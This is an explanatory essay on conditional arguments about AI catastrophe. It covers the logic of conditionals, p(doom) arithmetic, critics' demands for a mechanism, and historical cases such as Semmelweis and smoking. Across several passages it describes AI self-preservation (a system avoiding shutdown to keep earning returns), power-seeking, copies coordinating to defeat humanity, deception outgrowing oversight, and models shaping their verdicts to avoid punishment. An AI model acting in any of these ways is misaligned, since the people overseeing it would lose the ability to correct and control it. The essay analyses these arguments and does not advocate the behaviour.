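# Conditional Arguments about AI Danger and the Demand for a Mechanism

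## What is a conditional argument about AI danger?

A conditional argument about AI danger is an argument that disaster would follow if people built AI systems of a certain kind under certain conditions. Someone who makes it need not believe that anyone will build such systems. The title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has this form. "It" is superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics often reply that nobody can judge the claim until someone explains how the disaster would happen. The strength of this reply depends on which claim the critic is challenging and which part of the explanation is missing. Logic and probability theory make both easier to identify.

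The usual argument begins with the premise that companies may build superintelligent systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. Developers cannot yet reliably give a system exactly the goals they intend, so some of these systems would pursue other goals, which researchers call misalignment. Power, money and continued operation help with almost any goal (the thesis of instrumental convergence), so a misaligned system would tend to seek them. One such system, or many together, could be capable enough to get them despite human opposition. Humanity would then die out or permanently lose control of its future, and writers on the subject call either outcome an existential catastrophe.

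The philosophy paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) covers the middle of this outline in a single sentence that goes from misaligned goals through power-seeking to an attempt to disempower humanity. An online *Summary* of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise version puts more emphasis on planning. In this version, a system that can plan well would recognize that influence, weapons and money are useful.

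### Forecast, conditional and call to act

Yudkowsky has made three kinds of claim about AI that people often run together. The first is a forecast. On April 1, 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, he announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded, had a new strategy called "death with dignity", because humanity was obviously not going to work out how to align AI with human intentions. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with this episode in its review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Soares. The book's title makes the second kind of claim, a conditional, about what would happen if anyone built superhuman AI. The third is a call for action. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global treaty that bans all frontier AI research, with the bombing of data centers as the last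 resort against a country that breaks it. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) remarks that this is no overreaction "if you accept the premise".

A person can hold any of these claims without the others. Someone may accept the conditional but expect governments to stop the technology in time, and so not forecast disaster. Someone else may expect nuclear war to cause human extinction and have no view about AI. The call to act needs the most support. In addition to the claim in the book's title, the premise that the UnHerd writer mentions must include the beliefs that somebody is likely enough to build superintelligence without a treaty and that a treaty would prevent it.

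Ordinary reporting combines the conditional with a forecast and a call to act in a single phrase. Kaste (2025), in a piece for the American public radio network NPR, introduces Soares as saying that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. "Time is running out" is a forecast about when the technology will arrive, "stop" is a call to act, and the conditional is only implied. A listener who disagrees may have trouble working out which part they disagree with.

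### Why a false antecedent refutes nothing

In "if A, then C", logicians call A the antecedent and C the consequent. To get from the conditional to the forecast, someone has to add a premise:

- If anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions, everyone dies.
- Someone will build superintelligence under present conditions.
- Therefore, everyone dies.

An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with an argument that every toaster can travel through time, because every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold can travel through time. This argument is valid but not sound. The argument about superintelligence is also valid, but that alone doesn't show whether its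 conclusion is true.

The logician Ernest Adams proved that in a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion never exceeds the sum of the doubts about the premises. If two premises are each 99% certain, the conclusion is at least 98% certain. With a hundred such premises, the doubts add up to 100%, so the argument no longer guarantees any minimum certainty for the conclusion.

A critic who thinks that present methods will never produce superintelligence denies the second premise. If the critic is right, the argument is unsound and gives no reason to expect everyone to die. But this objection doesn't affect the first premise, and the conclusion might still be true for some unrelated reason.

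Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) illustrate the point about the first premise. In one, a person is told, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock," and leaves the wire alone. Most people would say that the truth of the remark still depends on whether the wire was live and whether the listener had insulation, and an electrician could check both without anyone getting hurt. In the other, a speaker warns a sceptical friend about a building, "If you go in you will get hurt." The friend stays outside and the roof collapses. The speaker feels vindicated, and the warning becomes "if you had gone in you would have got hurt". People give warnings like this in the hope that the antecedent will turn out false, so it would be odd to consider a warning refuted because someone heeded it.

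### Supposing the antecedent

In textbook logic, the material conditional "if A, then C" is false only when A is true and C is false, so it is true whenever A is false. On this reading, if nobody ever builds superintelligence, then "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is true, and so is "if anyone builds it, everyone lives to 150". A sceptic who thinks superintelligence is very unlikely to be built would have to regard both sentences as very probably true.

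The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the oddity with numbers. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Sue will not get a job offer, and thinks it only 10% likely that she would decline an offer if she got one. Read as a material conditional, "if Sue gets an offer, she will decline it" is 91% probable, which is the 90% chance that she gets no offer plus the 1% chance that she gets one and declines it. Yet this person thinks Sue would be 90% likely to accept an offer if she got one.

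The material conditional works well in mathematics, and it has had able defenders. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that sentences of this sort are true but misleading to say. That explains some awkward cases, but the problem in the Sue example concerns what a sensible person believes, even if nobody says the sentence.

The alternative goes back to a note of 1929 by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. When two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and neither is sure of p, they are, he wrote, "adding *p* hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then debating q from there. Philosophers now call this the Ramsey test. To assess "if A, then C", suppose that A is true, keep whatever other beliefs the supposition leaves standing, and ask how probable C is. The answer is the conditional probability of C given A:

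P(C|A) = P(A and C) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

For Sue, that is 1% divided by 10%, or 10%, which matches what the person in the example thinks. The calculation excludes the 90% of cases with no offer.

When people suppose A, they bring the rest of their beliefs with them, so the wording of A matters. "Someone builds superintelligence" and "someone builds superintelligence soon, with present techniques" are different antecedents and may deserve very different probabilities of disaster. The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* proposes a similar distinction for "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe. It separates p(doom) if superintelligence arrives soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from p(doom) all things considered. A commenter objects that developers will use whatever techniques exist at the time, so the figure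 for present techniques could greatly overstate the danger, and that readers would quote it as a forecast. The objection is a good reason to label the number carefully, but the number is still meaningful, just as the price of a house in its present state is meaningful even if the owner plans repairs.

### From the conditional to the overall probability

A conditional probability turns into a forecast only with the help of two other numbers: the probability of A, and the probability that C happens anyway without A. The law of total probability combines them:

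P(C) = P(C|A)P(A) + P(C|not-A)P(not-A)

Imagine a dam above a village. Let A be "the spillway gate jams in the next big flood" and C be "the village floods". The engineer who inspects the dam puts the chance of a jam at 10%. If the gate jams, she thinks the village has an 80% chance of flooding. If it works, the chance is 5%, since a bad enough storm would overwhelm even an open gate. Then

P(C) = (0.80 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.90) = 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125,

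or one in eight. The engineer who warns "if that gate jams, the village will probably flood" and the mayor who says "the village will probably be fine" may agree about every number. If workers then overhaul the gate and cut the chance of a jam to 1%, P(C) drops to just under 6%, while P(C|A) stays at 80%. Most of the danger that remains comes from storms that would flood the village with the gate open, and an argument confined to the gate would miss it.

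In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large survey asking LEAP, its regular panel of AI experts, about a catastrophe caused directly by AI that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and at 2% if it is slow. "Rapid" means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, and "slow" means AI that is only a capable assistant.

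A rough value for P(A) comes from an earlier round of the same panel. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panelists to say that the state of AI in 2030 best matches the rapid scenario. With A as rapid progress, and the slow scenario standing in for everything else,

P(C) = (0.10 × 0.23) + (0.02 × 0.77) = 0.023 + 0.0154 ≈ 0.038,

or a little under 4%.

The inputs to this calculation are inexact. The 23% is a guess about how other panelists will vote, which is not quite a probability that progress will be rapid, and the institute reworded its report after a reader pointed this out. Progress between slow and rapid presumably carries a risk between 2% and 10%, so the second term is probably too small. The panel's median answers also may not be consistent with each other, as one person's beliefs would be expected to be. The calculation does show where disagreement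 can enter. Someone who accepts the same risk for each rate of progress but puts the chance of rapid progress at 80% gets a total of 8.4%, more than twice as much.

P(A) and P(C|A) must refer to the same A for their product to be meaningful, so that 80% should not be taken from another of the panel's answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that before 2100 most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. That is a different antecedent, with a deadline seven decades later.

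A commenter on another forum post, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, proposed much the same arithmetic, splitting p(doom) into the probability of artificial general intelligence and the probability of doom given artificial general intelligence. Another complained that a p(doom) stated alone does not depend on anything people might do about the danger, and so comes to look like a constant of nature. That appearance is misleading because people can change the probabilities. In the dam example, overhauling the gate changes P(A), and raising the embankment would change P(C|A).

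### Motive, means and harm

None of these calculations shows why C would follow from A. That takes a mechanism, meaning the causal steps that lead from the assumed conditions to the harm. The dam's mechanism is easy to describe. Rust seizes the gate, the reservoir rises over the top, and the water runs down into the village. The AI argument is more complicated because the system itself is supposed to cause the harm through its actions, against the wishes of people who would try to stop it. Its mechanism therefore has three parts: why a system would act against people (the motive), how it could prevail (the means), and what would then happen to people (the harm).

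An AI system could have a motive to avoid being shut down without hatred or even consciousness. If the operators of an investment fund tell a system to maximize returns over ten years, plans that keep it running score better than plans that let the operators shut it down, because it earns no returns once switched off. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat the danger as a matter of which actions serve an objective, and they add that this does not imply that every capable AI must seek power.

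Some critics think this part is missing. The central complaint in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* is that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer also reports a result from the AI company Anthropic that counts against this complaint. When models grading transcripts learned that a negative verdict would bring "punishment" on the transcript's author, about 74% of their verdicts were positive. When positive verdicts brought the punishment, only 3% were. The models were evidently responding to the consequences of their verdicts, although that is still some way from pursuing an aim of their own for years against resistance.

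An argument can also avoid the complaint by including goals in its definition of artificial general intelligence. *Misalignment or misuse?* assumes that artificial general intelligence pursues goals, and suggests that anyone who doubts this treat it as part of the definition, since companies have strong incentives to build such agents. Part of the motive then belongs to the antecedent, so the mechanism no longer has to explain it. This makes the conditional easier to defend but may lower P(A), because A now requires somebody to build a system with goals.

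Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a means of defeating humanity that does not require superintelligence. It starts from an AI system that can do anything a human can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so whoever could afford to train one could afford to run a great many copies. The copies might come to outnumber people and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated against humanity. This account explains how AIs could win but assumes that they would try, so a critic who says it gives no mechanism is right only about the motive.

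The harm can be missing even when the other two parts are in place. A system that takes over the world's power stations and factories for its own purposes has the means to do enormous damage, but people might survive the takeover, as they have survived wars and famines. An argument for extinction might add that the system would go on to cover farmland with its own installations until nobody could grow food. Sienicki and Sienicki require such an argument to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, because human populations live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some would adapt. They count the permanent loss of human influence over the future as a separate outcome, which could happen gradually and without any disaster, as people hand over more and more decisions. An argument for that outcome has to explain why people could never take the decisions back.

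## What do critics want when they ask "how exactly"?

An engineer tells a town council that its footbridge will collapse if a crowd crosses it in step. Four council members ask her how, exactly, that would happen, but she could fully satisfy any one of them without helping the other three. One doubts that footsteps could shake that much steel. Another wants calculations that other engineers can check. A third has noticed that she invented the theory of vibration she is using, and asks which other bridges' behavior it has predicted correctly. The fourth already believes her and wants to know which part to reinforce.

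People who ask how AI would cause a catastrophe want different things, and defenders of the argument often answer a different question from the one the critic meant. The difference matters because the lack of an answer is sometimes a reason to think the danger is less likely and sometimes only makes the warning less useful.

### Could it happen at all?

In 2023 a group of prominent AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A week later the letter *Existential Risk?*, published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, called for "a real conversation about the realistic risks". It is well known how a virus or a warhead kills people. A critic who asks for the same clarity about AI wants to know what harm it would do and by what means. The question of motive comes later, because a machine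 that can't hurt anyone is no threat, whatever its goals.

Physical possibility is the easier half to show. In *Hard Takeoff*, part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, Yudkowsky accepted that physics limits what a finite machine can do, but thought this made no difference if the limits were far above the human brain. Later in the debate he gave a reason to think they are. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, so it should be physically possible to run a brain a million times faster without shrinking or cooling it. This is a decent answer to someone who thinks no mind could be much quicker than ours, but it doesn't explain how the quick mind would get factories.

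Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, pay more attention to such practical matters. They compare a robot weapon that escapes control to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software needs neither, and it can copy itself. The arms company Lockheed Martin divides a cyberattack into seven stages, and for each stage Dubber and Lazar cite AI tools that researchers had built or attackers were using. The tools were weakest at the last stage, where the attacker decides what to do inside the network and does it. Dubber and Lazar thought a reliable AI for that stage was possible but did not think anyone had one yet.

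One workable route is enough to satisfy a critic who doubts feasibility. If nobody can produce one, the danger becomes less likely, but how much less depends on how thoroughly people have searched. A proof that a chemical reaction cannot occur rules out every route that relies on it, while a few people failing to think of a good plan over a weekend is barely evidence. Defenders add that a superintelligence would find routes people miss, as a chess grandmaster finds moves a novice cannot foresee.

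### Cowen's request for a model

The best-known request for calculations came from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. On the blog Marginal Revolution (2023), he asked whether any leading journal had published a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. He had asked GPT-4 and took its roundabout answer as a no. He had also asked many people who ought to know, and one replied "zero". He had seen Carlsmith's report and two other papers, and didn't think they came close.

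Cowen argued that if the chance of catastrophe is 99%, or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the "basic mechanics and interlocking pieces". He asked young readers what they would infer about any other field with so few refereed models. He also granted that the lack of a paper did not make the claims wrong. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* records that he repeated the request on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023 and compared AI with COVID and climate change. In those cases, people can look at a model, decide whether they like it, and then test it against data.

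Cowen doubts the catastrophe much more than he doubts the technology. He has since signed a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. In terms of the dam example, he wants to know where P(C|A) comes from.

Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI and had written one of the papers Cowen rejected, replied that researchers had indeed been remiss about setting out their arguments in formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish power-seeking by misaligned AI as a credible scientific hypothesis, and thought that anyone who found it credible should prioritize investigating it, whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%. A commenter on the forum page about Cowen's challenge called any mathematical model at this stage "pretense of knowledge".

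Another person who took up the challenge built a small simulation in which alignment improves for a while and then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. Cowen reportedly agreed that it was cool, but not actual evidence. That seems right, because the simulation shows what happens if deception outgrows oversight, and people disagree about whether it will. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* was another direct reply, aimed at sceptics with a background in economics.

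Cowen's claim on EconTalk that there wasn't "a single model" was too strong even then. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) had already mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements and built software that could attach probabilities to them. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* later did something similar with Carlsmith's argument. These models organize people's guesses, whereas an epidemic model can estimate how fast a disease spreads from recorded cases. They are still useful because they give critics something specific to criticize. In a workshop described in a comment on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, participants noticed that the model included a stage in which AI causes a trillion dollars of damage before taking over. That stage didn't fit some of the scenarios they discussed, such as one in which people give a seemingly well-behaved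 system more and more power and it gains its resources legally.

A refereed model now exists too. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider "transformative AI", meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec lists the paper as published in the journal *Economic Modelling* in 2026. They use four probabilities:

- p₁, that such AI arrives within the period considered;
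- p₂, that it then takes over the most important decisions;
- p₃, that its goals are misaligned when it does;
- p₄, that a system with good goals at first cannot correct them when they later turn out to be mistaken.

Doom, which for them means extinction or permanent disempowerment, can come about through bad goals at the start or through good goals that go wrong:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

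Someone who sets all four probabilities at 50% gets 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, but puts the chances of takeover and misalignment at 30% each and keeps p₄ at 50%, gets 9% + 10.5%, or about 20%. These two people would give nearly the same p(doom) even though they disagree on three of the four probabilities.

The equation also assigns no probability to the step from takeover to extinction, because it assumes that doom is certain once a misaligned system has taken over. Growiec and Prettner support this assumption by pointing out that people need energy, that energy is finite, and that a system maximizing almost anything would try to acquire more and more of it. A reader who thinks some people would survive can add a fifth probability for extinction, and everyone can see how much it changes the result.

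Growiec and Prettner's paper only partly meets Cowen's request. He wanted a model that shows the risk to be high, but they decline to predict it. They find that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would pay a lot to remove the risk, even when its probability is low. Their model assumes the motive, the means and the harm. A model that fully met Cowen's request would cover all three and take its numbers from data, but there are no data on people losing control of an AI that outperforms them at everything.

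The lack of a model makes the danger less likely only if we would expect a model to exist if the danger were real. Cowen has a point about claims of 99%, because anyone that confident should have reasons strong enough to write down and let referees attack. The lack of a model is much less surprising for a claim of 10%, because someone can take a danger seriously while being very unsure how its parts fit together. Mostly, it is a reason to distrust precise figures, including low ones.

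### Hanson's complaint about untested ideas

Cowen wanted to see a mechanism, whereas Hanson wrote in December 2008, the day after *Hard Takeoff* appeared, that "it is easy, way too easy, to generate new mechanisms." His rule was to test ideas on nearby cases, where people know a lot, before applying them to distant ones. By this rule, an astronomer who explains the great voids of the distant universe by a new kind of matter should first try to find or make some of it nearby. A more detailed story about AI could be less convincing to a critic like this, since each added step may rely on another idea that hasn't been tested elsewhere.

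The idea he objected to concerned the means. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own design to get far ahead of everyone else very quickly. A simplified version of the disagreement needs only a little calculus. Let y be the speed of computers, and suppose that human researchers raise it by a steady percentage each year. Then

dy/dt = ky,

which is ordinary exponential growth. Now suppose the researchers are programs running on those same computers. When the computers are y times as fast, the researchers do y times as much thinking in a year, so

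dy/dt = ky².

If y starts at 1, the solution is y = 1/(1 − kt), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1/k. If k is 0.5 per year, that takes two years. But if each improvement also gets harder to find in proportion to y, one factor of y cancels and the growth is exponential again.

Yudkowsky had his own runaway model of this sort, though he didn't expect the growth to continue to infinity. Hanson replied that a theorist can easily get infinite growth on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. In real economies, he said, many such loops operate at once and usually add up to plain exponential growth.

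Yudkowsky's best answer was that past data fit too many theories. The history of computer speeds can be read as progress over time, per dollar invested, or per hour of thought by researchers. All three readings fit the past, and their predictions differ only when the researchers themselves speed up. He also asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before there were humans. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough information to do so.

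Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled what counts as tested. Hanson had his own model of an economy with machine workers, built from standard growth theory, and Yudkowsky complained that it left out minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add before his model became untested as well. Hanson appealed to the economists who had spent decades checking growth models against each other and against data. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that they rely on untested ideas. He suggests looking for examples and checking related ideas against each other, but says there is no general method. Yudkowsky was entitled to a clearer rule if Hanson wanted to reject one model as untested and keep another.

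Still, parts of the AI argument can partly meet Hanson's standard. Instrumental convergence, for instance, is a claim about agents in general, so we should see it in familiar ones. Companies that sell very different things do tend to build up cash and fight hostile takeovers. But companies are made of people, so this only modestly supports a claim about machines.

An argument is weaker if it relies on an idea that has no support of this kind. Anyone who believed in the danger because of that argument should move back toward the probability they gave the danger before hearing it. That probability will be close to zero for some people, but it may be higher for someone who was already worried about building machines more capable than people.

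### What should anyone do about it?

Dubber and Lazar have a more practical complaint. They say that AI safety researchers describe loss of control in "vague and *a priori* terms", which show that a catastrophe is conceivable but not how to prevent it. They single out a 2025 report by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for warning that a superintelligent agent's goals could clash with human interests without explaining how the agent would then cause large-scale damage. So they mainly find the means missing. This charge fits less well against another of their targets, the thesis of "gradual disempowerment", which holds that as institutions come to need people less, they stop serving them. That is already a causal account, though a broad one.

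The critics' own proposal shows what an answer would look like. States have reasons to build autonomous cyber weapons aimed at power, fuel and water, and a weaker state might want one that retaliates even after an enemy has cut the state off from its networks. The state supplies the aim, so nobody has to explain why a machine would develop hostile goals. The danger is that such a weapon gets out of control. Governments can act on this scenario by keeping these weapons away from rogue groups, developing ways to fight them, and maintaining backups for critical infrastructure that work without computers.

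They get this concreteness partly by making a different claim. Their antecedent doesn't include superintelligence, and their consequent is less severe, since their scale of catastrophes starts at the level of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, far short of human extinction. Their conditional may well be more probable than the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, but it can't replace it.

Dubber and Lazar go too far when they conclude from the vagueness of these accounts that people can wait for clearer signs unless AI takes off abruptly. A family that smells smoke can leave the house before anyone finds the fire. Similarly, a treaty against building superintelligence would, if it worked, block every pathway that starts with superintelligence, including those nobody has thought of. It would also require great sacrifices, which is a good reason to want more detail first. Less demanding and more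 specific measures need the detail even more. Choosing between better disease surveillance and larger food stores requires some view about whether an engineered virus or a famine is more likely. A warning that can't help with that choice is less useful, but its vagueness doesn't make the danger any less likely.

### Who owes the explanation?

Critics usually expect the people who warn about AI to explain the danger. According to the podcast summary that Cowen (2023) posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. The second criticism helps explain the first, because if restricting AI is the drastic step, the people who propose it should justify it.

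People who fear AI see building it as the drastic step. They think a company trying to build something more capable than all of humanity should have to show that it's safe, as a drug company must before selling a pill. The company also has the systems, staff and test results, while outsiders often have to argue from general principles because companies won't give them access.

Hanson put a burden on each side. He asked what Yudkowsky knew that others didn't, and why he couldn't tell them. But in the same post he compared AI developers to people who keep pit bulls, and said developers should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for plausible harm. Worried insurers would then test for dangers and slow development where necessary. This would work well for a system that might crash a bank but badly for extinction, since no insurer could pay and nobody would be left to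 claim. Hanson also recognized Yudkowsky's fear that developers, insurers and regulators would all badly underestimate the danger.

Separating belief from action resolves much of the dispute. A juror who thinks the defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, but doesn't have to pretend the figure is zero. Burdens of proof are rules for acting under uncertainty, and they can be heavier for some actions than for others. A credible hypothesis is enough to justify the further research Ngo wanted. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want needs far stronger support, and so does a decision to build a system that could kill everyone if its developers are wrong. In both cases, the people who want to act are responsible for justifying it, and "nobody has proved otherwise" is a poor justification.

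### Why both sides feel cheated

Arguments about "how exactly" often go wrong in the same way. A defender, pressed for an example, describes an AI that kills people with an engineered virus. A biologist explains why the virus wouldn't spread as described. The defender replies that this doesn't matter, because a superintelligence would find some other way. The biologist took the example seriously, only to have the objection dismissed, and may start to suspect that no objection would ever count and that the argument is therefore unfalsifiable. The defender feels cheated too, having given one example out of many because someone insisted, and then being told that the whole argument has failed.

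The law of total probability shows how much the rebuttal should count. Suppose the defender puts the danger at 30%, and would go up to 40% if the virus story survived expert scrutiny. If they thought it had an even chance of surviving, they have to go down to 20% when it fails, because today's 30% must be the average of the two. If they thought it had only one chance in ten, they need only go down to about 29%:

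0.30 ≈ (0.40 × 0.1) + (0.289 × 0.9)

So a defender who would have counted the story's success as evidence for their argument has to count its failure as some evidence against it. But the failure is only weak evidence if nobody expected the story to hold up. Several failures with a common cause would be more serious. If every proposed route needed years of laboratory work that people would notice, for example, the biologist would have found a general problem with the means. It would help if the defender said at the start how much they expected the example to prove.

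## Did earlier warnings need a mechanism to be believed?

Scientists have often had to decide whether to believe a claim that nobody could fully explain. When the claim was about something already happening, such as deaths on a hospital ward, people could count and compare cases, so the lack of a mechanism was usually a weak reason for doubt. When it was about a disaster that had never happened, there were no cases to count, and the case for believing it depended almost entirely on the mechanism.

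### Childbed fever in Vienna

In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics, one where doctors and medical students attended births and a second where midwives did. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the death rates from the published records and found that 11.3% of the women admitted to the first clinic between July 1840 and October 1846 died, most of them from childbed fever, an infection. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* puts the rate in the second clinic at around 3 to 4%. Women begged to go to the second clinic. An official commission blamed the deaths on foreigners, bad ventilation and dirty linen.

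Ignaz Semmelweis was an assistant physician in the first clinic. In March 1847, a colleague of his died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. The colleague's body showed much the same damage as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever. Doctors and students often examined women after working on corpses, while the trainee midwives took no part in autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that "cadaverous particles" on the doctors' hands caused the fever, and in mid-May he introduced handwashing with chlorine. From June 1847 to February 1849, the death rate in the first clinic was 2.0%. In 1848, the only full calendar year of washing, it was 1.3% in both clinics.

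A change of staff had already provided another test. From November 1846, a doctor who rarely did autopsies held Semmelweis's post, and the death rate fell to 4.9%. It rose to 18.3% in April 1847, Semmelweis's first full month back. Healthier women were probably better able to time their arrival and avoid the first clinic, which makes the comparison between the two clinics less reliable but can't explain why deaths fell within the first clinic when the washing began.

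In Semmelweis's time, nobody could explain how an invisible trace of a corpse made a healthy woman ill. Louis Pasteur grew the bacterium from a patient's blood about thirty years later, and until then many doctors blamed bad air, the weather or the heavens. Stang and colleagues count the lack of a germ theory among five likely reasons why Semmelweis failed to persuade leading doctors. The other four are that statistics were new to medicine, and that he waited until 1861 to publish his main work, wrote at tedious length and insulted his opponents.

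Doctors had some grounds for doubting Semmelweis's account of the cause. He could produce a similar disease in rabbits, but couldn't explain why some of the rabbits stayed well. In the autumn of 1847 deaths rose again after staff examined a living patient with a discharging cancer and did not wash afterwards, so corpses could not be the only source. But a doctor could reject his theory about particles from corpses and still accept the washing, which was cheap and evidently worked. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* uses the Vienna clinics to distinguish these two judgments. People can have good evidence that one thing causes another and still find the explanation unsatisfying because they don't know the mechanism.

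### Drifting continents and cigarettes

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, rock formations on one side of the Atlantic continue on the other, and both sides have fossils of the same small freshwater reptile. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents through the ocean floor. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak to overcome the strength of the floor.

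Jeffreys was right about the forces, but geologists who rejected drift altogether went further than his calculation justified. Many of them explained the fossils by land bridges that had sunk beneath the Atlantic. That theory also lacked a plausible mechanism, since continental rock is lighter than the rock under the oceans and shouldn't sink into it. In the 1960s, magnetic surveys showed that new ocean floor forms at ridges and spreads outwards, and geologists came to see the continents as part of larger moving plates. There had been other reasons to be cautious about Wegener's claims; for example, he estimated that Greenland was moving away from Europe by meters a year, when the true rate is a few centimeters. A geologist in 1930 could reasonably have thought drift less likely than not, but had no good reason to dismiss it.

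The evidence about smoking was much stronger. In a 1950 study, the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared hospital patients who had lung cancer with similar patients who did not. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the 649 other men. *When “facts” are not facts* calls the study the prime example of causal inference in epidemiology. But nobody knew what smoke did inside a lung cell to start a tumor, and the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that the same genes might make people both want cigarettes and develop cancer.

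Arithmetic makes this kind of explanation hard to defend. Suppose smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, and a gene is entirely responsible. The gene would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers, and more than that if people without it sometimes got the disease too. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes Hill making the same point without the numbers, that any rival cause in the environment would have to be "so intimately linked with cigarette smoking" that people should easily detect it. Doubt was reasonable in 1950. By the end of the decade, studies that followed healthy people for years had found the same pattern, and not knowing how smoking caused cancer in cells no longer justified much doubt.

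### Should medicine insist on a mechanism?

In a 1965 lecture, Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal, including its strength, whether the supposed cause came first, and whether the connection is biologically plausible. He did not intend them as "hard and fast rules". He thought a plausible mechanism was helpful but nobody should demand one, because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. Semmelweis's critics lived before germ theory, so their sense of what was plausible was a poor guide.

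Hill still took mechanisms seriously. *Protocol*, a plan for a review of research on face masks, recounts that he ran a successful trial of the drug streptomycin against tuberculosis but did not think the result was enough to establish that the drug was effective, because bacteria could become resistant to it. Here, knowing a mechanism was a reason to be more careful about good data. But having a mechanism in mind does not improve the data. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), in *Turtles all the way down*, observe that many epidemiologists describe a possible mechanism at length because they assume it somehow reflects on the quality of their work. *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality* treats plausibility as relevant to whether a cause is real, but as something that comes from outside the study.

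The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson took a stricter view in 2007. According to *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice*, they advised the health sciences to base causal claims on evidence of both correlation and mechanism. Philosophers have since developed this thesis under the name Evidential Pluralism, and *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* explains the reasoning behind it. If A and B are correlated, A may cause B, but B may also cause A, something else may cause both, or the correlation may come from biased selection or chance. Evidence of a mechanism helps to exclude these other explanations, but it is not enough on its own, because some other process in the body may cancel the mechanism's effect.

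The main objection to Russo and Williamson's thesis is that doctors seem to have established that smoking causes lung cancer well before anyone could describe how. Defenders can reply that the thesis requires only good evidence that some mechanism exists, and that by the 1950s researchers had produced tumors on mice by painting them with tobacco tar. This reply answers the objection by making the thesis less demanding. On this reading, Semmelweis had some mechanistic evidence too, since his colleague's autopsy suggested a route from the corpse to the patient. The thesis therefore gives little support to a critic who wants the AI argument to spell out every step.

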